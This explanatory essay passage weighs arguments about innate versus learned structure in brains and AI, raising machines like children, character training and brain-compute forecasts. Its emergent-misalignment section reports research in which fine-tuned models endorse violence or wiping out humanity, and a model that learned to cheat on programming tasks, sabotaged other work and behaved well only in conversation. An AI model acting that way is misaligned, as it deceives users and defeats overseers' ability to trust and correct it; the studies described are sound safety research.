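Face recognition, Yudkowsky's example of built-in machinery worth keeping, is a good case for comparing the two views. People and monkeys have patches of cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to other things, and these patches are in roughly the same places in every individual. If genes specify a face mechanism, the patches should form even in an animal that has never seen a face.

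In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues published an experiment on this, *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*. Caretakers wearing welders' masks raised monkeys by hand, so the monkeys saw no faces. Brain scans showed that these monkeys had not developed face patches. They did have patches for other categories, including hands, and the basic map of the visual field in their cortex was normal. Monkeys raised normally tend to look at faces, whereas these looked more at hands, which they had seen every day.

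The researchers proposed that a monkey is born with a map of the visual field but no template for a face. In their account, it looks at whatever matters in its surroundings, which for most monkeys means looking straight at faces repeatedly. This trains the part of the map that handles the centre of vision, so the face patches end up in the same place in every monkey even though no gene codes for faces.

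The monkeys may instead have been born with the beginnings of a face mechanism and lost it through disuse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that deprivation can have this kind of effect by keeping one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first months. Neurons that would normally have responded to both eyes came to respond almost only to the open one. The evidence about where monkeys look is also mixed. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys kept from seeing faces for six months to two years still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. And in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found face-selective responses in the usual region when people blind from birth felt models of faces with their hands. The region doesn't seem to need *visual* experience of faces, perhaps because of its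 connections to other parts of the brain.

So the monkey results show that experience is needed, but not that it is enough. Artificial networks can help test whether it is, because engineers know exactly what was in them at the start. In the 2022 paper *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained one network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects and a third to do both. The first two networks did poorly at each other's tasks, while the third did about as well as the specialists at each task.

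They then switched off the units in the third network that contributed most to recognising faces. Its performance on faces fell much more than its performance on objects. Switching off the units most important for objects had the opposite effect. Training had largely split the network's later layers into two systems, one for faces and one for objects, although nobody had designed a separate part for faces. The programmers had chosen face recognition as a task and provided many labelled examples, but they had not specified how the network should do it.

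### Specialised parts in language models

Something similar happens in language models. Badr AlKhamissi, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues looked for it in 18 models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), using a method from neuroscience. Researchers find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison inside each model and picked out the small fraction of units that responded most strongly to real sentences. Disabling those units made the models much worse at language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm.

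The results were less consistent for other abilities. The researchers used tests that neuroscientists designed for reasoning and for thinking about other people's minds, and found specialised units in some models but not in others. Training evidently doesn't always divide a network the way psychologists would. Developers sometimes build in divisions by giving a model separate subnetworks, called experts, and letting it learn which to use for each piece of text. In 2024, researchers at the French company Mistral AI examined one such model, Mixtral, and found no obvious division of its experts by subject.

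These studies weaken a common argument for innate modules: if damage to one region takes away one ability and leaves the others intact, evolution designed that region for that ability. The same kind of damage produces the same kind of pattern in networks whose weights started as random numbers. A brain's specialised regions might still be innate, but we can't infer that from the pattern of damage, because it would look much the same if the regions were learned.

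### Genes and the wiring of the brain

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made perhaps the best-known case against pure learning in 2019, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. He argued that animals do not learn most of what they do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Animals have too little time and too few examples to learn such abilities from scratch, so their genes must encode much of the wiring that produces them.

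The genes can't do this by listing connections, and Zador made this point with the same arithmetic as Cannell. Cannell's round figures are 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the neuron each connection leads to would take about 3,700 trillion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, which is too small by a factor of about 600,000. Zador called this a "genomic bottleneck" and concluded that genes must encode compact rules for wiring a brain.

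Cannell inferred from the bottleneck that little is innate, while Zador inferred that the innate part is highly compressed, and the arithmetic is consistent with both. The colt is better evidence, and it counts against any version of universal learning that leaves no room for inborn skills. Cannell's version leaves some room, and he could reply that humans, who are born nearly helpless, rely on learning more than horses do. Walking is also very different from algebra. Nobody's ancestors were selected for algebra, so at least some human abilities must come from fairly general learning.

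The point is less damaging for engineers. An artificial network doesn't need useful abilities from the start, as a newborn animal does to survive, and its developers can give it far more experience than any animal gets. Zador himself suggested that training a network is more like evolution and learning combined than like an animal's learning alone.

### The difference in data

Language models need far more text than a child hears or reads. A child encounters fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13. Developers of leading models now rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, a typical rate for English, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child encounters.

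The comparison is a little unfair because Qwen3's training text also covered 119 languages and dialects, a lot of computer code and more factual knowledge than any child has. Children also see, touch, move and talk with people who respond to them. When researchers limit the training text to what a child might get, models do better than the raw ratio suggests. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, reported in 2023 that the winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. However, the tests dealt mostly with grammar and basic language understanding, and a model that passes them is still far from having a teenager's general competence.

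The gap probably means that people start with something current models lack. It could be innate knowledge, as Tooby would expect, or a better learning method. The word counts alone aren't enough to tell which it is.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks it is mostly a better method. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts from 2022, he estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts no more useful than a network with random weights. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains detailed innate circuits for drives and reflexes and supplies the signals that train the learning parts. So he sides with Cannell about the cortex and with the evolutionary psychologists about much of motivation.

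But Byrnes doesn't think that language models use the brain's method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered. Humans developed language, science and industry without an earlier civilisation's text to imitate, whereas language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing. People also keep learning throughout their lives. A deployed model can use the information it is given, but its weights normally stay fixed until its developers retrain it. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually find the brain's method and that it will need much less data and computing power.

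One can reply that developers have moved beyond imitation. Reinforcement learning can reward answers no person wrote, and developers could update a model's weights during use if they found it worthwhile. Byrnes doubts that such additions can turn a system built on imitation into one that keeps learning as people do. His argument from human history shows that brains can keep learning without a text to copy, but not that the brain's method is the only one that works. Each new ability developers get out of language models makes that stronger conclusion harder to defend.

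He disagrees with people who think present methods are sufficient. If he is right, a second general learning method will be better than the first, and engineers still won't have to design a mind part by part.

### Separate verdicts for brains and for AI

Whether brains learn by one universal method is undecided. The extreme version of the claim, in which the cortex starts out blank and can become anything, is false, but few people have ever held it. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, points out that even the behaviourists, the psychologists who most emphasised learning, assumed a rich set of inborn drives, reflexes and habits of attention. He defends a moderate position, that rational thought can develop without innate theories or concepts, given enough general machinery for learning. The findings from monkeys and ferrets fit that position fairly well but don't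 establish it. Artificial networks don't establish it either, because they may reach the same abilities by another route.

The universal learning claim is *borne out* for AI. Developers train one large network on a broad range of material, and it learns to translate, write programs and work through mathematics without anyone designing a part for each. The structure they still build in, such as the network's layout, is general. Tooby's claim that no master algorithm for general intelligence could exist is *refuted* for machines, and so is Yudkowsky's expectation that designers would have to work out the mind's subsystems in advance.

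This weakens the risk argument less than it might seem to. A designer who builds a mind from parts knows what most of them are for, but training produces parts that nobody planned, and researchers have to look for them afterwards, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did. If training can produce a face system that nobody designed, it might also produce motives that nobody designed, without the deliberate step that Tooby thought motives would require.

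## Raising a machine like a child

Parents shape their children's motives without designing them. If training can build a machine's abilities, perhaps people could also give it a good character by treating it well and teaching it right from wrong. Researchers proposed versions of this idea for decades, but Yudkowsky thought it rested on a basic mistake about children.

### Turing's child machine

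In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that programmers who want an adult mind should write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He guessed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

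Turing expected that an experimenter would need several attempts, building one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought the machine could not go to school without the other children making fun of it. But he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

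The teacher would use rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. Turing defined them as signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done, and his definition did not mention feelings. He also predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the pupil, as the people who train language models are today. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

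Turing wanted a machine that could think like an adult, but he said little about whether it would be morally good. Later writers took up that question.

### Lessons in the right order

The most detailed plan came from Ben Goertzel, who led the AI projects Novamente and OpenCog, and his colleague Stephan Vladimir Bugaj. They drew on the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. Piaget held that children's thinking develops in a fixed order of stages. At about six or seven, children begin to reason logically about things they can see, and at about eleven or twelve they begin to reason logically about abstract possibilities. Kohlberg looked for similar stages in moral reasoning. He asked boys about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and classified their reasons rather than their answers. In his scheme, people first think about punishment and advantage,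 then about approval and the law, and some eventually think about general principles.

Goertzel and Bugaj adapted Piaget's stages to programs that reason with uncertain information. They called the stages infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive, and defined them partly by how well the program controls its own chains of inference. In 2008 they presented a matching theory of ethical development at a workshop after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) reprints tables from it, with stages running from "pre-ethical" through "conventional" and "mature" to "enlightened". A pre-ethical system shows empathy only erratically. A conventional one understands the Golden Rule and the idea of law, and a mature one can apply principles to new situations. To reach the mature stage, a system has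 to combine Kohlberg's reasoning about justice with the concern for particular people that his critic Carol Gilligan thought he had neglected.

The practical advice was to match the lessons to what the machine could already understand. A system that has not yet learned to share, for example, would learn little from a lecture on the nature of justice. Goertzel and Pitt planned to use a game world in which human players would teach the machine by rewarding or reproaching it and explaining why. The machine would also see how the teachers treated other people. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, had already warned that hypocrisy would be dangerous, because a machine that learns by imitation could pick up antisocial behaviour from its human companions.

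Psychologists now treat both stage theories as rough descriptions at best. A child's level depends a good deal on the task and on experience. In Mexican villages, for example, potters' children understand unusually early that reshaping a lump of clay does not change the amount. Kohlberg's theory has held up less well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* covers long-running disputes over it, including Gilligan's objection. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from 27 countries found the lower stages almost everywhere, but principled reasoning, which Kohlberg ranked highest, was rare and seemed to be missing from many village societies. Moral reasoning is also only moderately related to moral conduct, so improving a machine's reasoning may not make it good.

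Stage theories of child development would matter little to AI developers even if they were right. Pretraining mixes nursery rhymes with legal judgments, and the model learns from all of them at once rather than in stages. In *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, Goertzel (2023) remarked that language models could already assess the goodness of actions well, though he thought them far from general intelligence. He and Bugaj had not expected ethical judgment to come first.

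### The detached lever

Yudkowsky set out his objection in the essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). He took the name from a story he had heard about an old television series. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids, find the lever that controls this power, and carry the lever back to their own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to raise an AI in a loving family were making the heroes' mistake. His argument has three steps:

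1. Kind treatment makes children kind only because evolution gave them ways of responding to it.
2. A machine has no such responses unless its designers deliberately build them in.
3. So a loving upbringing does nothing by itself for a machine.

Yudkowsky supported the first step with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the coat may think that the cold alone produced the coat. Similarly, returning kindness for kindness is a more complicated trait than being kind to everyone. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be easier to program a machine to be nice unconditionally than to program one to become nice if its parents treated it well. If a machine only wanted to make as many paperclips as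 possible, being raised by loving parents would not change what it wanted.

This argument works better against a cruder proposal than Goertzel's. Bugaj and Goertzel pointed out that people are "wired for imitation", and they intended to build imitation into their system. Goertzel and Pitt also planned to start it off with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. They advised against copying human motivation closely, partly because they thought human empathy begins in physical closeness to parents, which a machine in a game world or a metal body would lack. Both sides therefore agreed that the system needs some built-in machinery before teaching can work, but they disagreed about how much it needs and whether anyone could build it safely.

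### What children bring with them

Good evidence supports the first step. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. The same home affected the two infants very differently. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never learned to talk, while Donald began to imitate her food calls.

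Yudkowsky's own example was creole languages. Children who hear a mixture of broken languages grow up speaking a full one, so they must be adding something to what they hear. Linguists dispute how much of a creole's grammar the children invent, since some of it may come from the adults' native languages. A clearer case comes from Nicaragua, where new schools in Managua in the late 1970s brought together deaf children who had no sign language in common. Over the following years, successive groups of pupils turned one another's gestures into a language with its own grammar.

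The Bucharest Early Intervention Project comes closer to testing the effects of kindness than either of these cases. Its researchers chose at random which of 136 young children from Romanian orphanages would move to foster families. The fostered children were more likely to form secure attachments to their caregivers, especially if they moved before the age of two. Good care evidently matters a great deal, and the fact that timing matters too suggests that infants are ready to respond to it from early on.

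Yudkowsky's other example, that the Soviet Union failed to raise selfless workers, is weaker. It suggests that upbringing has limits, but not that any particular inborn response sets them. The findings on children also don't show that evolution built a separate mechanism for each response. A few drives, such as an infant's need for comfort from a familiar person, might be enough to produce the responses when combined with general learning. The first step is sound with that qualification.

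### How developers train a character

Current practice differs most from what Yudkowsky imagined at the second step. He asked whether programmers were going to write, line by line, the code that makes a mistreated AI resent them. They didn't have to, because a model with no evolved ancestors still learns from the writing of people who have them. To predict how a letter of apology continues, or what a character in a novel does after a stranger helps her, the model has to learn regularities in how people respond to kindness, insults and betrayal.

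Pretraining also teaches the model how cruel and dishonest people behave. After pretraining, a model can continue a sermon or a blackmail note, and it has no settled character. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and often follow this with reinforcement learning. *Character training* is the part of this process that gives the model a consistent personality and values, usually from a written description.

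In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, an influential way of doing this. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles, and these choices determine the rewards in reinforcement learning. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains the reasons for the values it describes instead of laying down rules. Goertzel and Pitt had also wanted teachers to explain their decisions.

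Because companies rarely publish their full methods, outside researchers built their own version, which Sharan Maiya and colleagues describe in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open models to take on eleven different characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters produced by instructions alone or by adjusting the models' internal activity. The models' general abilities hardly changed. The same training procedure can therefore give a model a fairly robust character, whether good or bad.

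Earlier training text also matters. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well cut the models' misalignment score, a measure of how often they favour harmful or uncooperative behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the score. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. This is perhaps the nearest thing to evidence that a good upbringing helps a machine, though these models were much smaller than the leading ones.

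### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence on the other side came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples expressed a view about people or recommended harming anyone.

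The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a wider set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Some answers suggested violence to make quick money, and others argued for wiping out humanity.

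*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested as educational material. In the educational version, the assistant still wrote insecure code but did not deceive anyone. So the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a security hole from a user who trusted it.

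Other researchers have since produced the effect in many ways. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on medical, financial or sports data.

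These percentages are less precise than they look. Most come from a short list of questions and an AI judge, and the rate can change a lot with a different judge or cut-off. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They found that two models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The effect isn't just an artefact of the questions, though, because models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of it.

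To find out why such narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger in the misaligned models. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in their own models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The proposed explanation is that the model learned about wicked characters during pretraining, and the bad examples led it to act like one of them.

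Researchers still disagree about this. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than only shifting it towards a bad one. It is also unclear whether ordinary human writing can cause the effect, since most of the training examples came from other AI models. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably produce it with the villain stories, but question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from those stories did. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports broad misalignment from human-written chemistry answers on an online forum, and the most downvoted answers had a larger effect.

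If the persona explanation is roughly right, human text supplies the responses that Yudkowsky thought a machine would lack. A person who spent months secretly sabotaging clients might become more callous in general, and people write stories in which dishonesty in one thing goes with dishonesty in others. The model seems to have learned that association. But the experiments also support the more general point behind his essay, that the effect of a lesson depends on how the learner works internally. After being trained on examples of bad programming, the model sometimes wrote that it wanted to rule the world. The experimenters had not foreseen this and couldn't have worked it out by reading the examples.

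The results also raise doubts about how deep a trained character goes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, among models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, those that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more of their alignment after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that only about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment their tests could detect. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions and badly when the prompt resembles its harmful training examples.

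In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar result in more realistic training. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to sabotage other work. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks by itself as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, much as the educational framing had done for insecure code.

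### Verdicts on the proposal and the objection

Turing's method of building a learner and then educating it has worked very well for giving machines abilities. It is still undecided whether an upbringing can make a machine reliably good. Developers can give a model a recognisable character that withstands a fair amount of pressure, but training on a few thousand examples about an unrelated subject can undo it, and good behaviour in conversation does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

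Yudkowsky's objection is *refuted* as an argument about present AI, because its second step is false. A machine can acquire human-like responses to how people treat and teach it without anyone designing them. His first step still holds, as does his conclusion about a network that has not yet learned anything from people. The paperclip maximiser with loving parents is still a fair warning about a machine whose goals are already fixed, but developers instead begin with a machine that has learned to imitate almost everybody, and they have to make sure it consistently plays the character they chose.

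## The brain as a measure of computing power and a design to copy

Turing's child machine needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and several early writers studied the brain to try to work out how powerful. If they knew how many operations per second a brain performs, they could use the falling price of computers to predict when machines would match it, which gave the risk argument a rough date. Some also expected engineers to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

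### Moravec's retina

Nobody could count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec began with a part of the visual system that he could compare with his own programs. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of processing an image. He took its job to be detecting edges and movement, which robot vision programs also did. His 1998 estimate has three steps:

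1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10 million × 100 = 10⁹ (a billion) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 10⁵ (100,000) times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second.

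Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

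The third step is a big extrapolation because it assumes that a piece of brain does as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, which he reached by scaling up by the number of neurons rather than by size.

Moravec predicted that computers with this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, launched in 2022 at $1,599, could perform about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. (Instructions and FLOP are different units, but the difference hardly matters in estimates this rough.) Moravec also expected companies to train programs on "big computers at the factory" and then copy the results into large numbers of smaller machines, which is much like what AI developers do. Both forecasts are *borne out*. But the card's computing power doesn't by itself provide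 a program that thinks like a person.

### Why the estimates disagree

Bostrom also counted signals between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He treated this as close to an upper limit because neurons often have to fire in large groups for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a clever program might replace a thousand neurons with something much simpler. Moravec's estimate depends on such shortcuts. It leaves only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one.

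Bostrom's firing rate was probably much too high. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 firings a second. Using one a second in Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's own calculation multiplies 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

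The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations a second as his estimate of the brain's computing power in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, scaling up from simulations of small parts of the brain. One program needed about 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds as well as people do. That task occupies perhaps a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum suggested 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take a thousand calculations for each signal at a synapse, which brought the total to 10¹⁹.

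Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the "singularity", needed a further assumption about how much computing power the singularity would require. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, the computers made each year would have about as much power as all living human brains in the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts asks why the upheaval should wait until computers are a billion times more powerful than all human brains, and Kurzweil's calculation doesn't explain this well.

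The estimates differ mostly because researchers made different choices about how much of the brain's activity a machine must reproduce. They differ even for the retina. According to Carlsmith, the retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changing light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling those numbers up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, though the networks may be doing far more arithmetic than necessary.

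How much computation it takes to match a brain is undecided, and the answer may not be a single number. Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A program that works quite differently from a brain might need much less.

### Biological anchors

All these figures are for running a mind, but training one with deep learning usually takes far more compute. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

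Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training cost in a long draft report in 2020. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first asked how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020. Since nobody had done it, she compared the task with six biological quantities, or "anchors", and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. The summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these figures:

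| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-like network, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
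| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-like network, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. She assumed that the model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain for each second of experience. She estimated its number of weights from the proportions of existing networks, and the number of training examples from how data requirements grow with model size. She then multiplied by the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months or years for one that has to learn to run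 a company. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode, or 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve and how much companies would spend, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. Scott Alexander's first essay on the report, *Biological Anchors*, adds that she put the chance by 2031 at 10%.

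### A childhood of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra thought a machine would need about a thousand times more, partly because human inventions usually take more resources to produce than their natural counterparts and partly because babies may start with useful knowledge from evolution. She then raised the estimate again, to about 10²⁸, because if much less were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already.

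Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These are about 20 and 500 times the unadjusted figure for one upbringing. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

So developers can now use about as much computation as a growing brain performs, and probably far more. In that sense, a shortage of computing power is no longer a good reason to think that human-level AI is far away. But the ratio of 500 doesn't measure how much better brains are at learning. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so one upbringing could take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training could equal between 5 and 50,000 upbringings. The brain estimate also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth, and the model's total includes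 training on far more text than any person could read.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this whole way of forecasting was a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and other forecasters. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they must also use computation in very different ways, and that we have no reason to expect the amounts to match just because we don't know the details.

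In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but no graph of the other two, and either could move the date by decades.

The imaginary Moravec reasonably answers that evolution has no foresight, so if it produced general intelligence with a certain amount of computation, competent engineers shouldn't need vastly more. Yudkowsky replies that by this logic supercomputers should already match a spider's vision and agility better than they do. He also expected that someone who really understood intelligence could build it with less computation than the brain uses, since chips are more precise than neurons and can do many more steps in sequence.

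He was right that we can't derive a date from the brain alone, but the comparison with watts doesn't show that the brain's computing power is useless for forecasting. Developers have fairly reliably obtained better models by using more training compute, so compute helps predict what a model will be able to do. The brain's computing power is therefore at least a sensible starting point for an estimate, though the margin of error is many factors of ten.

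### Why the date came out too late

Cotra moved her estimate from about 2052 to 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026 the original date looked decades too late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traces most of the error to one number and argues that her main premises were good, since AI did advance mainly through larger training runs and companies spent about as much as she expected.

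That number was the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Together with cheaper chips and higher spending, it determines the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of calculation adjusted for how well developers use it. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Instead it grew 10.7-fold a year, because raw compute grew 3.6-fold and methods became 3 times as efficient. She had expected methods to improve by only about 30% a year.

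Alexander describes the gap as about twelve factors of ten, which would take nearly 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a halving every two to three years because she expected a broad task to be harder to improve on than a simple test. But researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that test, and progress at the frontier turned out to be faster. Her slower rate explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is less than a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She had warned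 readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

So the most damaging mistake had nothing to do with brains. Alexander adds that the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a human brain learning from tasks that last hours or days.

Alexander is less generous to Yudkowsky, who expected a new approach to overtake the old one before the date Cotra forecast. He thinks this has not happened. The nearest candidate is the change around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, but he considers it too small to count.

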